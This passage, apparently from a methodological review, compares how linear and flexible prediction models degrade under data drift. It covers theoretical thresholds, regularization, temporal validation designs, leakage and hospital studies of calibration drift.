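Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, prove a more general version that allows any number of inputs. They assume that the inputs have the same distribution in the training data and the later data, and that the best possible prediction has the same linear part in both. What remains is a nonlinear part, g<sub>s</sub> in the training data and g<sub>t</sub> later, which is uncorrelated with every linear rule. If both models have learned their parts without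 error, the linear model has the lower mean squared error on the later data when

$$A=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[g_s(X)\,g_t(X)\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[g_s(X)^2\right]}<\frac{1}{2}$$

The quantity A measures how much of the learned pattern still holds. In the example with one curve, it is g(t)/g(0). With limited training data, the threshold becomes

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{V_F-V_L}{2\,\mathbb{E}\left[g_s(X)^2\right]}$$

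where V<sub>F</sub> and V<sub>L</sub> are the average estimation errors of the flexible and the linear model. With the numbers above and V<sub>L</sub> = 0, this is 0.5625, which matches 0.225/0.4. The second formula also assumes that the estimation errors are unrelated on average to the later pattern and to its change, which Lin and colleagues call a strong simplification.

The paper contains no experiments, so it establishes what would make a linear model more accurate but not how often this happens. Its results apply to squared error. According to the paper, classification and the accuracy of probabilities need separate analysis.

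### Why the curves might change and the slopes might not

Lin and colleagues suggest that unrecorded inputs, which can produce concept shift, are one reason a nonlinear pattern might not last. If nobody records frailty, for example, a flexible model can learn to use a particular combination of age and recent hospital visits as a proxy for it. A new admissions policy could then make that combination a poor proxy.

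However, this mechanism favours the linear model only if the linear part of the link between recorded and unrecorded inputs stays the same while the rest changes. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this is not guaranteed. The same policy could just as well change the simple link between the number of visits and frailty, which a linear model would also have learned.

They also show that incomplete records can weaken curved relations more than linear ones. If the true state and the recorded value are jointly normal with correlation r, a component of degree k is multiplied by r<sup>k</sup>. At a correlation of 0.5, the linear component keeps half its size, the quadratic a quarter and the cubic an eighth. This may help explain why simple models capture so much of the achievable accuracy. But it does not show that curved relations change more over time than linear ones, and a purely quadratic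 relation would become weaker without becoming linear.

### When the linear relation changes

A linear model has no special protection against a change in its own coefficients. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, studied this problem for ridge regression. Let β be the list of true coefficients in the training data and β̃ the list in the later data. For a very large number of uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, and an amount of shrinkage tuned to the training period, they found that more training data improves later predictions only if

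$$\frac{\beta\cdot\tilde\beta}{\lVert\beta\rVert^2}>\frac{1}{2}$$

If every coefficient falls to 40% of its old value, training on more of the old data makes the predictions worse, and a model that ignores the inputs would be more accurate. The threshold is one half, as it is for the curve. The argument for leaving out an unstable curve therefore applies equally to an unstable slope.

*Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (Coqueret and Laguerre, 2025) extends the theory of very large linear models, such as those used to forecast stock returns, to changing coefficients. With uncorrelated inputs, no shrinkage and fewer inputs than training cases, the change increases the error by the squared distance between the old and new coefficients. Drift can therefore greatly increase the error of a linear model with thousands of inputs.

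A linear model may nevertheless have an advantage if the analyst refits it regularly, because it needs less data and can rely on recent cases alone. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, give an example that reverses the usual assumption: the slope changes by η in every period, while a curve of strength γ stays the same. Apart from constant factors, the best training window and the resulting limit on the error are:

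| Model | Best window | Limit on the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | η<sup>−1/2</sup> | γ² + η<sup>1/2</sup> |
| Flexible (kernel method) | η<sup>−3/5</sup> | η<sup>2/5</sup> |

If η is 0.0001, the best windows are about 100 and 250 periods. The linear model then has the smaller upper limit on error if γ is below about 0.12, even though it misses a stable curve and the part it does learn keeps changing. Because these are only upper limits, the actual errors could be in a different order.

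Capponi and colleagues also predicted the returns of 17 American industries from 1990 to 2016. In over half of the industries, a ridge regression trained on the latest 64 months was more accurate during the three recessions in that period than a random forest trained on all past data. The models differed in both form and training window, so the ridge regression's advantage may not have come from its linearity.

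### Regularization as protection

Friedman's main reply to Hand is that a flexible model does not have to use all its flexibility. Regularization is any restriction that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, such as a penalty on large coefficients or a limit on the size of trees. Almost all modern methods have a setting that controls the amount of regularization. The resulting models range from one that makes the same prediction for everyone to one that follows every detail of the training data. Many older methods offer less control. For example, ordinary logistic regression fails completely when there are many more inputs than cases.

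Analysts commonly choose the setting by cross-validation, in which they repeatedly fit the model to one part of the training data and test it on the rest. Both parts come from the same period, so cross-validation doesn't account for later drift. When drift is likely, Friedman therefore recommends stronger regularization than cross-validation would select.

The earlier illustration shows how much this could help. Suppose that the analyst multiplies the learned curve by a factor s, where s = 0 gives the linear model and s = 1 the full flexible model. The added error is

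$$\bigl(g(t)-s\,g(0)\bigr)^2+s^2v$$

With the same numbers as before, suppose the curve falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The added error is 0.04 for the linear model, 0.06 for the full flexible model, and 0.005 for the half-strength model (s = 0.5). The half-strength model is more accurate than the linear one as long as the curve stays above 0.1125. If any of the curve remains in its original direction, some positive value of s gives a smaller error than leaving the curve out.

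The difficulty is choosing s. The best value is

$$s^*=\frac{g(t)\,g(0)}{g(0)^2+v}$$

which depends on the future strength of the curve. Ideal cross-validation would assume that g(t) equals g(0) and choose about 0.89. If the curve then fell to 0.2, the added error would be 0.04, the same as for the linear model.

Hand agreed with Friedman about regularization, but argued in his rejoinder that analysts who have no idea how much they need have no reason to expect a heavily regularized modern method to beat an older, simpler one. In the illustration, however, even a rough guess can help. Setting s = 0.5 beats the linear model if the curve keeps more than about 28% of its original strength, and the linear model is the best choice only if the curve disappears or reverses.

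Heavier regularization can also be a mistake. In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) proved that when the later data differ from the training data, the best ridge penalty can be negative, which enlarges the coefficients. Similarly, in the illustration, the best s is about 1.11 if the curve strengthens to 0.5. A penalty may also shrink the wrong inputs. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) tested penalties meant to suppress shortcuts, which are inputs that predict the outcome in the training data without causing it. Some also pushed the weights of real causes close to zero.

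As a compromise, Gayler proposed fitting a linear model first and then fitting a tree to its errors. He expected this to limit the deterioration because most of the prediction would come from the linear part. But if the tree fits the whole curve, the combined model has the same added error as the flexible model in the table. The protection comes from keeping the tree's contribution small, which is again a form of regularization.

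### How to decide when more structure is worthwhile

How much protection a model needs against drift depends on the field. Friedman thought drift was more common in finance and consumer behaviour than in science and engineering, where the underlying laws tend to be stable. Hand conceded that it might be more apparent in credit scoring and fraud detection than in Friedman's scientific applications. Hospital data resemble both kinds, because the biology of a disease may stay the same while treatments, patients and record-keeping change.

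Stine asked how an analyst should decide whether to look for more structure, since people who look only for simple models will find only simple models. His own regression model of bankruptcy predicted much less well without interactions. Hand answered that analysts should always look for structure but set priorities, because reducing the error rate by half a percentage point with a larger neural network is often less useful than choosing the right measure of performance or realising that the training data do not represent the new cases. This is sensible advice, but an analyst cannot use it to decide whether a particular curve or interaction should stay in the model.

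Stine had also hoped for a range of real cases in which complex models failed. Hand replied that no single case could settle the matter, because a critic could always respond with a more elaborate model that allowed for the drift. Hand's claim is about analysts who use standard methods without knowing what will change, so a fair test must prevent anyone from adjusting the models afterwards. Lin and colleagues propose such a test. Before seeing any outcomes from the new setting, researchers fix a linear and a flexible model and state which of the flexible model's additional patterns they expect to hold.

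## Testing a model on later data than it was trained on

Lin and colleagues propose fixing two models and then waiting for new outcomes, which can take years. Most researchers instead use records they already have, fitting a model to the older ones and testing it on the newer ones. This is called temporal validation. The right test design depends on the question, and is sometimes a random split, which ignores time.

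### When a random split is right

In a random split, the analyst sets aside a random share of all cases for testing. The score then measures how well the model handles other cases from the same period. In *Beyond IID*, Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) imagine two people who work with the same table of bank transactions. Alice looks for fraud among past transactions for investigators to follow up. Her unlabelled transactions come from the same pool as her labelled ones, so a random split is right, and a test on later transactions would understate her model's performance. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens. His model will be used only on new transactions, but a random split would train it on transactions made after the ones in the test.

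The paper introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets. Its curators chose each dataset's split based on how people would use the predictions, so a table with dates does not automatically get a time-based split.

The way the data are split can greatly affect a model's measured performance. In *Aeolus* (2025), which presents a dataset of flight delays, the AUROC of seven models was on average 0.057 higher with a random split than with a time-based one. A simple neural network had an AUROC of 0.645 with the random split and 0.600 with the time-based one, although its share of correct predictions was almost the same (68.8% and 68.9%). These gaps do not measure drift alone, because the two splits also use different flights for training and testing.

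### A single cut-off date

The simplest time-based design is to train a model on all the data from before a certain date and test it on later data. This estimates how well a model built on that date would have done in the period that followed. The test period should be about as long as the time the model will be used before someone refits it, which Purucker and colleagues call the refit horizon. For example, if a hospital will keep a model for three years, a two-week test gives little evidence of how well it will do over that time.

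Testing with a single cut-off date gives only one result, and the test period may be unusual, for example because it contains an epidemic or only winter months. Measuring how much worse a model performs on later data also requires a score on cases from the training period that the model did not train on. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) therefore set aside random rows from the training period, as many as in the later test set, and score each model on both sets.

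Even then, part of the gap may arise because the later cases are harder for any model to predict, for instance if the patients are more alike. This matters less when comparing a linear model with a flexible one, since both are tested on the same cases.

### Rolling the cut-off forward

In a rolling-origin design, the analyst repeats the test with several cut-off dates. Each model trains either on all the data up to its cut-off (an expanding window) or only on the most recent part of that data, such as the last three years (a sliding window). BeyondArena uses expanding windows and leaves out any cut-off with less than half of the data before it.

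The average over cut-offs estimates how accurate a model is when it is refitted regularly, but it gives little information about how the model's accuracy changes over time if it is not refitted. If every test period is the year right after the cut-off, even ten cut-offs measure accuracy only in the first year, not five years later.

Expanding windows give the later models more training data, which can hide that later periods are harder to predict. Sliding windows keep the length of the training period constant, but they put models that need a lot of data at a disadvantage, so the window length can determine which model scores best. In both versions, neighbouring training sets may share most of their cases, which makes an average of ten scores less certain than an average of ten independent results.

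### A fixed test year

Another design keeps the test cases the same and varies the age of the training data. Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, applied it to records from 15 public hospitals in Hong Kong. They used CatBoost, a program for boosted trees, to train ten models, each on a single year's admissions from 2008 to 2017, and tested them all on the admissions of 2018.

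The AUROC for predicting deaths was 0.8516 with training data from 2008, peaked at 0.8809 with data from 2013, and was 0.8783 with data from 2017. The average error in the predicted length of stay fell more steadily, from 2.72 days with data from 2008 to 2.62 days with data from 2016 or 2017.

This design estimates how useful old data are for predicting current cases. The test is equally difficult for every version of the model, but the training years can differ in ways other than age, such as the number of patients or the quality of the records. The results also depend on 2018 having been a normal year.

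Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 2013 data carried over to 2018 especially well, but the result could also be due to chance. With about 9,800 usable admissions per year and a death rate of about 17%, an AUROC of 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.005, which is twice the difference between the 2013 and 2017 versions. Some of this error cancels because both versions are tested on the same patients, but the choice of training patients adds more noise. The 2008 version's deficit of 0.027 is much harder to attribute to chance.

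The paper's headline AUROC is higher, at 0.9070, and comes from five-fold cross-validation on randomly split admissions from all years. The drop from 0.9070 to 0.8783 does not isolate the effect of one year's drift, because each cross-validated model was trained on about 86,000 admissions and the 2017 version on only one year's worth.

Logistic regression reached 0.8794 in the cross-validation, but Zhao and colleagues did not include it in the test on 2018 data. The study therefore shows that old training data made boosted trees less accurate, but not whether a linear model would have lost less accuracy.

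### Testing on a stream

Some data arrive one case at a time, as card payments do. Researchers then often use test-then-train evaluation: the model predicts a case, receives the true outcome, and learns from it before predicting the next one. If f<sub>i−1</sub> is the model after i − 1 cases and L is the loss, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, the average loss after t cases is

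$$E_t=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}L\bigl(y_i,\,f_{i-1}(x_i)\bigr)$$

Analysts use each case first to test the model and then to train it, so no case has to be kept out of training. But a plain average of the errors counts the earliest ones as much as the latest, so analysts often give older cases less weight. If each case counts 0.99 times as much as the one after it, the weights add up to about 100 times that of the latest case.

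The result describes a system that keeps learning, and a fixed model could do much worse. The result is also too optimistic if outcomes take time to arrive. If a bank needs 30 days to confirm that a payment was fraudulent, a model scoring today's payments can have learned only from payments at least 30 days old. Instant outcomes also make some predictions too easy. When fraud comes in bursts, a rule that repeats the last outcome can score well without using any inputs, so it is a useful baseline.

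In some tasks, earlier outcomes are available. One of the datasets that Rubachev and colleagues use comes from a forecasting competition held by the trading firm Jane Street. Following the competition's rules, they let the models use outcomes from earlier in the test period as inputs for later predictions.

When data arrive as a stream, logistic regression can adjust its coefficients slightly after every case, whereas analysts usually refit boosted trees in batches. A difference in performance between the two models may therefore come from how they are updated rather than from whether they are linear or flexible.

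### The temporal drift matrix

Holzinger and Colletti recorded the results for their neural networks in a temporal drift matrix, which combines several of these designs in one table. They divided the data into K periods and, for each period, trained one model on all the data up to the end of that period. The entry M<sub>ij</sub> is the score on period j of the model trained on data through period i.

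Each row shows one model's results over time. Each column compares models of different ages on the same cases. The Hong Kong study made the same kind of comparison, but trained each model on a single year of data. The entries just to the right of the diagonal are the results of a rolling-origin test with expanding windows.

For the diagonal and everything to its left, Holzinger and Colletti used the 30% of each period's cases that they had kept out of training. For later periods they used all the cases, since the model had seen none of them. Three averages summarise the matrix:

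$$\text{In-period}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i}M_{ii},\qquad \text{Future}=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}M_{ij},\qquad \text{Decay}=\text{In-period}-\text{Future}$$

For measures such as squared error, where lower is better, the decay is the future score minus the in-period score.

The AUROCs in this example are invented. Each cell gives the flexible model's AUROC first and the linear model's second.

| Trained through | Tested on period 1 | Tested on period 2 | Tested on period 3 |
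| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Period 1 | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.75 |
| Period 2 | 0.83 / 0.79 | 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.78 |
| Period 3 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.85 / 0.80 | 0.88 / 0.82 |

The flexible model's in-period score is the average of 0.84, 0.86 and 0.88, and its future score is the average of 0.78, 0.74 and 0.80. The same steps for the linear model give:

| Model | In-period score | Future score | Decay |
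| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flexible | 0.860 | 0.773 | 0.087 |
| Linear | 0.810 | 0.767 | 0.043 |

The flexible model's accuracy drops twice as much as the linear model's on future data, but is still slightly higher on average. The one exception is two periods after training, when the linear model is ahead by 0.75 to 0.74. The flexible model is therefore the better choice for someone who refits every period, but may not be for someone who refits less often.

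For the same model, the performance gap measured along a row can differ from the gap measured down a column. Along the first row, the flexible model's AUROC falls by 0.10, from 0.84 to 0.74, which is the decline its users would see. In the third column, the old model's AUROC is 0.14 lower than the newest model's (0.74 against 0.88), which is the performance users lose by not refitting.

The decay also includes an effect of the amount of training data, which is separate from ageing. The last model has a diagonal entry but no future entries, while the first model has the most future entries. With ten periods, the entries in the in-period score come from models trained on 5.5 periods on average, and those in the future score from models trained on only 3.7. If more data makes a model better, this difference by itself produces some decay. Comparing each model's diagonal entry with its own later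 scores avoids the problem. In the example, this reduces the average decay from 0.087 to 0.070 for the flexible model and from 0.043 to 0.035 for the linear one. Holzinger and Colletti also report such comparisons for selected cut-offs.

### Leakage

All of these designs fail if the model gets information during testing that it would not have in use. This is called leakage, and a cut-off date does not prevent it.

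Leakage can come from the inputs. A hospital's database may contain diagnosis codes that staff entered at discharge, and a model that predicts deaths at admission must not use them. BeyondArena's curators checked every input in their time-based datasets for such leakage. Inputs that summarise the past need particular care. Rubachev and colleagues gave their flight-delay models the past delay rates of each airport and airline, computed only from training-period flights on earlier days. This prevents leakage but may be too strict, because an airline could keep updating the rates while using the model.

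Preprocessing can also leak information from the test period into the training data, for example when an analyst fills in missing values with averages over all years or selects inputs by their correlation with the outcome over all years. The analyst should make these choices using the training data alone and then apply them unchanged to the later data. Sometimes the analyst can't undo a leak because it occurred before the data were published. Purucker and colleagues rejected datasets whose publishers had already condensed the inputs in a way that revealed the distribution of the test cases.

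Removing incomplete records can also make a test unrealistic, although it is not leakage. Zhao and colleagues excluded 33,251 of 140,904 admissions, nearly a quarter, because of missing values. A model in daily use would also have to make predictions for such patients.

Repeat patients are harder to handle because a time-based split can put the same person's earlier visits in the training data and later visits in the test data. A flexible model may then base its predictions on features that identify the patient instead of signs of the disease. In BeyondArena's musk dataset, many rows describe different shapes of the same molecule. When Purucker and colleagues split it at random instead of keeping each molecule's rows together, almost every model had an error of zero.

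Excluding returning patients from the test is not always right, because hospitals do treat them, but including them can create the appearance of drift. Suppose a flexible model is correct for 95% of the patients it has seen before and 80% of new ones, while a linear model is correct for 80% of both. If returning patients make up 40% of the test cases in the first year and 10% in the third, the flexible model's accuracy falls from 86% to 81.5% and the linear model's stays at 80%, although no disease or treatment has changed. Scoring new and returning patients separately would show that the flexible model's accuracy had not changed for either group. Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by using only each patient's first intensive-care admission.

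Finally, outcomes can arrive late. A model built on 1 January can learn only from outcomes known by that day, even if the database now contains later ones. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a rolling test of models that predict the use of homelessness services over 12 months. For the model dated 1 January 2019, the latest outcome period began on 1 January 2018, because any later period would not have ended yet. The researchers also used earlier 12-month periods, three months apart, going back to 2013.

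Including recent cases only when their outcome is already known would bias the data. If the outcome is death within a year, the only patients from last month with a known outcome are those who have already died.

### Which data to tune on

The analyst must choose a flexible model's settings, such as the number of trees or the size of a network. Training often stops once the score on separate validation data no longer improves. The validation data must come from before the cut-off, but researchers disagree about which part of the earlier data to use.

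Researchers often validate a model on the newest data from before the test period. TabReD, a benchmark of eight datasets with time-based splits, does this and trains each model on the older data. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, criticise this choice for two reasons. The model never trains on the newest cases, which are probably the most similar to the test cases. The validation data are also closer in time to the training data than the test data are, so they favour settings that suit a smaller shift.

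Cai and Ye measured the two effects separately, using three neural networks. Training on more recent cases improved the scores by 1.62% on average when the validation and test data stayed the same. Using validation data at a more realistic distance in time improved them by 0.59% when the training and test data stayed the same. The first average depends heavily on two datasets, house prices and shopping offers. The error for house prices fell by 5% to 14%, while the scores on six of the eight datasets changed by about 1% or less and did not always improve.

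They then compared complete methods of splitting the data before the cut-off, always testing on the same later period. Splitting it at random into training and validation data improved the scores of 11 flexible models by an average of 2.17% over the TabReD method. Their own method, which trains on the newest data and validates on older data, improved them by 2.18%. A linear model gained about 1.4% and 1.6% respectively, so the choice of split affects both kinds of model.

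Cai and Ye prefer their own method to random splitting because its scores are more stable. Their standard deviation was 17% higher than with the TabReD method, while with random splitting it was 154% higher. Part of this gap is due to how they measured it, because the random-splitting figure includes variation between three different random splits.

BeyondArena reports an ablation, a test that changes one part of the procedure at a time, that seems to support the opposite conclusion. Purucker and colleagues tuned a linear model, boosted trees and extremely randomized trees (a relative of the random forest) by cross-validation within the training data. They compared splitting that data at random with splitting it by its structure, for example into blocks of time. On average, the structured splits led to better test scores. The linear model and the boosted trees benefited, while the extremely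 randomized trees hardly changed.

The two results mostly do not conflict, because the two papers use different time-ordered methods. TabReD never trains on the newest data. BeyondArena uses each block for validation in turn and averages the resulting models, so most of them have trained on the newest block. Random splitting can therefore beat TabReD's method by supplying more recent training data, but it does not have this advantage over BeyondArena's.

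It is less clear whether random validation is worse in itself. The ablation combined time-based datasets with grouped ones, where random splitting also separates rows that belong together, and it used only one cut-off per time-based dataset. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) notes that there is no standard procedure and reports results for random splitting, the TabReD method and Cai and Ye's method.

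Rubachev and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect by keeping the training data the same and tuning neural networks and boosted trees on either later data or random cases from the training period. With small training sets, the choice of tuning data usually made little difference to scores on later test data. With about a million or more training cases, tuning on random cases from the training period could make those scores worse as the training set grew, even while scores within the period improved. The harm was greater for neural networks than for boosted trees. Cai and Ye's datasets had at most about 424,000 cases, which may be why random validation did so well in their tests.

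A related experiment suggests a reason. On data from the training period, larger networks were more accurate, and their advantage grew with more data. On later data, networks with about 100,000 parameters did about as well as much larger ones for most datasets. Tuning on data from the training period can therefore lead to a model that is too flexible, as Friedman warned about cross-validation. It can also bias a comparison in favor of a linear model, which has fewer settings to get wrong.

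After tuning a model on the latest data, an analyst can keep the chosen settings and refit it on everything before the cut-off, including the data used for tuning. The number of trees or training steps has to come from the first fit, because the refit leaves no validation data for deciding when to stop.

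## Hospital studies that followed linear and flexible models for years

Hospitals often keep a prediction model for years without refitting it. The studies closest to this situation fit several models to the same old records, leave them unchanged and score them on later periods. Each model's scores form one row of a temporal drift matrix. The longest comparisons described here used admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals.

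### Kidney injury and deaths in veterans' hospitals

*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) compared seven models that predict which patients will develop acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) in hospital. The researchers fitted the models to admissions from 2003 and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. In *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (2018), Davis, Lasko and colleagues compared seven models that predict death within 30 days of admission. They fitted these models to admissions from 2006 and tested them on admissions from 2007 to 2013.

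Both comparisons included several forms of logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network. Some of the regressions were ridge and lasso models, which add these penalties to the usual loss:

$$\text{Ridge (L2): }\lambda\sum_j\beta_j^2\qquad\qquad\text{Lasso (L1): }\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

A larger λ shrinks the coefficients more. The lasso drops some inputs by setting their coefficients to exactly zero, while ridge keeps every input. Both leave the model linear.

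None of the models got noticeably worse at ranking patients for either outcome, but their predicted probabilities became less accurate. *Validation is not enough* reports a similar pattern for models in daily use, whose calibration worsened earlier and further than their discrimination.

In the kidney study, all seven models overpredicted the risk. The overprediction grew for the regressions but stayed small and stable for the random forest and the neural network. These two flexible models also stayed calibrated over ranges of predicted risk that covered more of the admissions than the regressions did. They drifted less and gave better probabilities in the later years.

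Among the models predicting death, only the neural network's calibration was stable. Ridge regression, a penalized linear model, drifted about as little as the random forest, and both drifted less than the other regressions. Ordinary logistic regression and the lasso, which uses a different penalty, drifted most.

In the VA data, the flexible models kept their ability to rank patients, as the linear ones did, and their probabilities mostly deteriorated less over time. Hand's argument that fine patterns fail first would suggest the opposite. The VA data don't test his claim directly, because he measured error rates and was concerned with small leads in accuracy. A stable AUROC for every model neither confirms nor rules out such leads.

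### Case mix, predictor effects and event rate

Three changes in the patients could have caused the drift, and an analyst can check for each separately. Counting outcomes year by year shows whether the event rate has changed. Comparing the inputs across years, for example by training a classifier to tell old admissions from new ones, shows changes in case mix. Refitting the model on each year's data shows whether the predictors' effects have changed.

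In the kidney study, the growing overprediction closely tracked changes in the rate of kidney injury. That explains why all seven models erred in the same direction, but it cannot explain why overprediction grew more in some models than in others. Under pure label shift, every calibrated model's odds become wrong by the same factor, so the random forest would have overpredicted about as badly as the regressions. The researchers found that the methods diverged when the associations between predictors and outcome changed, which is concept shift.

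Davis and colleagues attribute the drift in the mortality models to case mix, and found no such link with the death rate or with changing associations. A change in case mix alone can spoil the calibration of a model that has left out an interaction. Suppose the risk of death is 2% for patients with neither diabetes nor heart failure, 4% for patients with one of them and 20% for patients with both. At first, a quarter of patients have neither condition, a quarter have only diabetes, a quarter have only heart failure and a quarter have both. A logistic regression without an interaction term then predicts the following:

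| Patients | True risk | Predicted risk | Share at first | Share later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither condition | 2% | 1.1% | 25% | 10% |
| Exactly one | 4% | 4.9% | 50% | 80% |
| Both | 20% | 19.1% | 25% | 10% |
| All, at first | 7.5% | 7.5% | | |
| All, later | 5.4% | 5.9% | | |

The model is right on average at first because its errors cancel out. Later, the group whose risk it overstates has grown, so it predicts about 10% too many deaths even though every patient's true risk is the same as before. A tree that puts the patients into their four groups would correctly predict 5.4%. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a Vanderbilt University thesis that covers both VA outcomes, reports that the random forest and the neural network were less susceptible to drift from case mix, as this example would suggest.

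The thesis also reports that ridge regression drifted less than other regressions. A missing interaction cannot explain this, because ridge is just as linear as they are. Ridge may have drifted less because it spreads weight across correlated inputs. Suppose two laboratory results are almost always equal. An ordinary regression might give them weights of 3 and −2, and a ridge regression 0.5 and 0.5. When both results are 1, each model adds 1 to the log-odds. If later patients often have a 1 on the first test and a 0 on the second, the ordinary regression adds 3 and the ridge regression adds 0.5. If both tests truly contribute equally, ridge stays correct and the ordinary regression greatly overstates the risk. The lasso gives less protection because it may keep one test and drop the other.

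The sources partly disagree about the role of the event rate. The thesis links increasing overprediction by all models, for both outcomes, to declining event rates. Davis and colleagues link the mortality drift to case mix rather than the outcome rate, and they describe the neural network as stable. The two causes are hard to separate when they occur together. In the table above, the death rate falls from 7.5% to 5.4% only because the case mix changes, so an analyst who plotted overprediction against the death rate would find a link there too.

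### British heart surgery

Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reported results for five models, including boosted trees, in *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*. Their data covered 227,087 adult heart operations in 42 British hospitals between January 2012 and March 2019, and 2.76% of patients died in hospital after surgery. They fitted the models to the 157,196 operations from 2012 to 2016 and tested them, without refitting, on the 69,891 operations from January 2017 onwards.

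Besides boosted trees and logistic regression, Dong and colleagues tested a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine, which separates the classes with the widest possible margin. All five models used the inputs of EuroSCORE II, which include age, kidney function and the urgency of the operation. The support vector machine's predicted probabilities were much worse than those of the other four models.

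They scored each model every month on a composite of five measures and fitted a straight line to the 27 monthly scores. They also compared the first three months of 2017 with the first three months of 2019:

| Model | Start of line | Slope per month | Drop, early 2017 to early 2019 | Median in early 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees | 0.755 | −0.000720 | 0.0288 | 0.716 |
| Random forest | 0.753 | −0.000685 | 0.0244 | 0.713 |
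| Logistic regression | 0.742 | −0.000696 | 0.0205 | 0.710 |
| Neural network | 0.741 | −0.000830 | 0.0272 | 0.705 |

Boosted trees had the highest score at both ends of the period. Going by the slopes, they declined about 3% faster than logistic regression, and the time until the two lines cross would be

$$\frac{0.755-0.742}{0.000720-0.000696}\approx 542\text{ months}\approx 45\text{ years}$$

This figure shows how small the difference in slope is compared with the gap in level. It is not a forecast, because we can't reliably extend a line fitted to 27 months over 45 years, and a tiny error in either slope would greatly change the result. The lines would cross after nine years if the logistic regression's slope were −0.00060, and would never cross if it were −0.00073.

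Comparing the two winters gives a very different impression. The boosted trees' lead over logistic regression shrank from 0.0138 in early 2017 to 0.0055 in early 2019. At that pace, it would have vanished after another 16 months. The straight lines use all 27 months, while the winter comparison uses only six and depends heavily on whether those were typical. But comparing the same months of the year avoids the seasonal swings that Dong and colleagues saw in the scores. The neural network's line falls most steeply, but boosted trees lost the most between the two winters.

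### How the composite score works

The composite, which Dong and colleagues call the clinical effectiveness metric, is the geometric mean of five numbers:

$$C=\bigl[\text{AUROC}\times F_1\times \text{NB}\times(1-\text{ECE})\times(1-\text{Brier})\bigr]^{1/5}$$

The F<sub>1</sub> score measures how well a model's alarms match the actual deaths. With TP for deaths the model flagged, FN for deaths it missed and FP for false alarms,

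$$F_1=\frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP}+\text{FP}+\text{FN}}$$

NB stands for net benefit, which weighs correct alarms against false ones. At an alarm threshold t, the usual formula for n patients is

$$\text{Net benefit}=\frac{\text{TP}}{n}-\frac{\text{FP}}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

At a threshold of 10%, one correct alarm offsets nine false ones. Dong and colleagues add a similar term for patients without an alarm and average the result over all thresholds. Mortality was under 3%, so this average includes many thresholds that no surgeon would use.

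A geometric mean responds to percentage changes, so small factors can dominate it. Over the whole test period, the main factors were:

| Measure | Boosted trees | Logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.834 | 0.819 |
| F<sub>1</sub> | 0.279 | 0.264 |
| Net benefit | 0.904 | 0.902 |
| 1 − ECE | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| 1 − Brier | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Composite | 0.728 | 0.717 |

On a logarithmic scale, where the factors' contributions can be added, about three quarters of the boosted trees' lead comes from F<sub>1</sub> and most of the rest from the AUROC. Calibration contributes almost nothing because both models have values close to 1.

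This makes the composite a poor measure of drift, since F<sub>1</sub> depends on how common deaths are. Suppose a model flags half of the patients who die and 5% of those who survive. Its F<sub>1</sub> is 0.32 if mortality is 3% and 0.25 if mortality is 2%, although it separates the two groups equally well in both cases. If the other four factors stayed the same, that drop in F<sub>1</sub> would lower the composite by 4.6%. The boosted trees' fitted line fell by 2.6% over the whole test period, so a moderate change in mortality could produce or hide a decline of that size. Such a change would affect all the models similarly, so the composite is safer for comparing models in the same month than for measuring how fast any of them declines.

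The AUROC line for boosted trees starts at 0.843 and falls by 0.00068 a month. The random forest's line starts at 0.839 and falls by 0.00038 a month. Logistic regression and the neural network both start at 0.831, and their lines fall by 0.00093 and 0.0014 a month, respectively. On this measure, logistic regression started lower and fell faster than either tree-based model. After 27 months, the lines are at about 0.825 for boosted trees, 0.829 for the random forest and 0.806 for logistic regression.

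The models rank differently on calibration. Logistic regression's expected calibration error stayed almost constant at about 0.010, while the other models' errors grew slightly, and by March 2019 logistic regression had the lowest error. In the VA hospitals, by contrast, ordinary logistic regression was among the models whose calibration drifted most. But the differences in the British data are tiny. After 27 months, the fitted calibration errors of logistic regression and the random forest differ by only about 0.0006, or 0.06 percentage points of risk.

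All these slopes are also uncertain. An average month had about 2,600 operations and, at the average mortality, roughly 70 deaths. With so few deaths, the standard error of a monthly AUROC is about 0.03. The slope of a line fitted to 27 such months therefore has a standard error of about 0.0007, which is as large as the boosted trees' slope. Some of this noise cancels when two models are tested on the same patients, but a difference of 0.00025 between the slopes of boosted trees and logistic regression is still weak evidence that one model's AUROC declines faster.

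Dong and colleagues report much greater certainty, with P values below 0.0001 for most comparisons. But their tests between models treat the results from 1,000 bootstrap samples, which are random resamples of the same patients, as separate observations. Drawing more resamples could make such P values arbitrarily small without adding any patients. For the same reason, the published 95% interval for the boosted trees' composite, from 0.728 to 0.729, is far too narrow. The composite's standard deviation across resamples was 0.005, which implies an interval of roughly 0.718 to 0.738.

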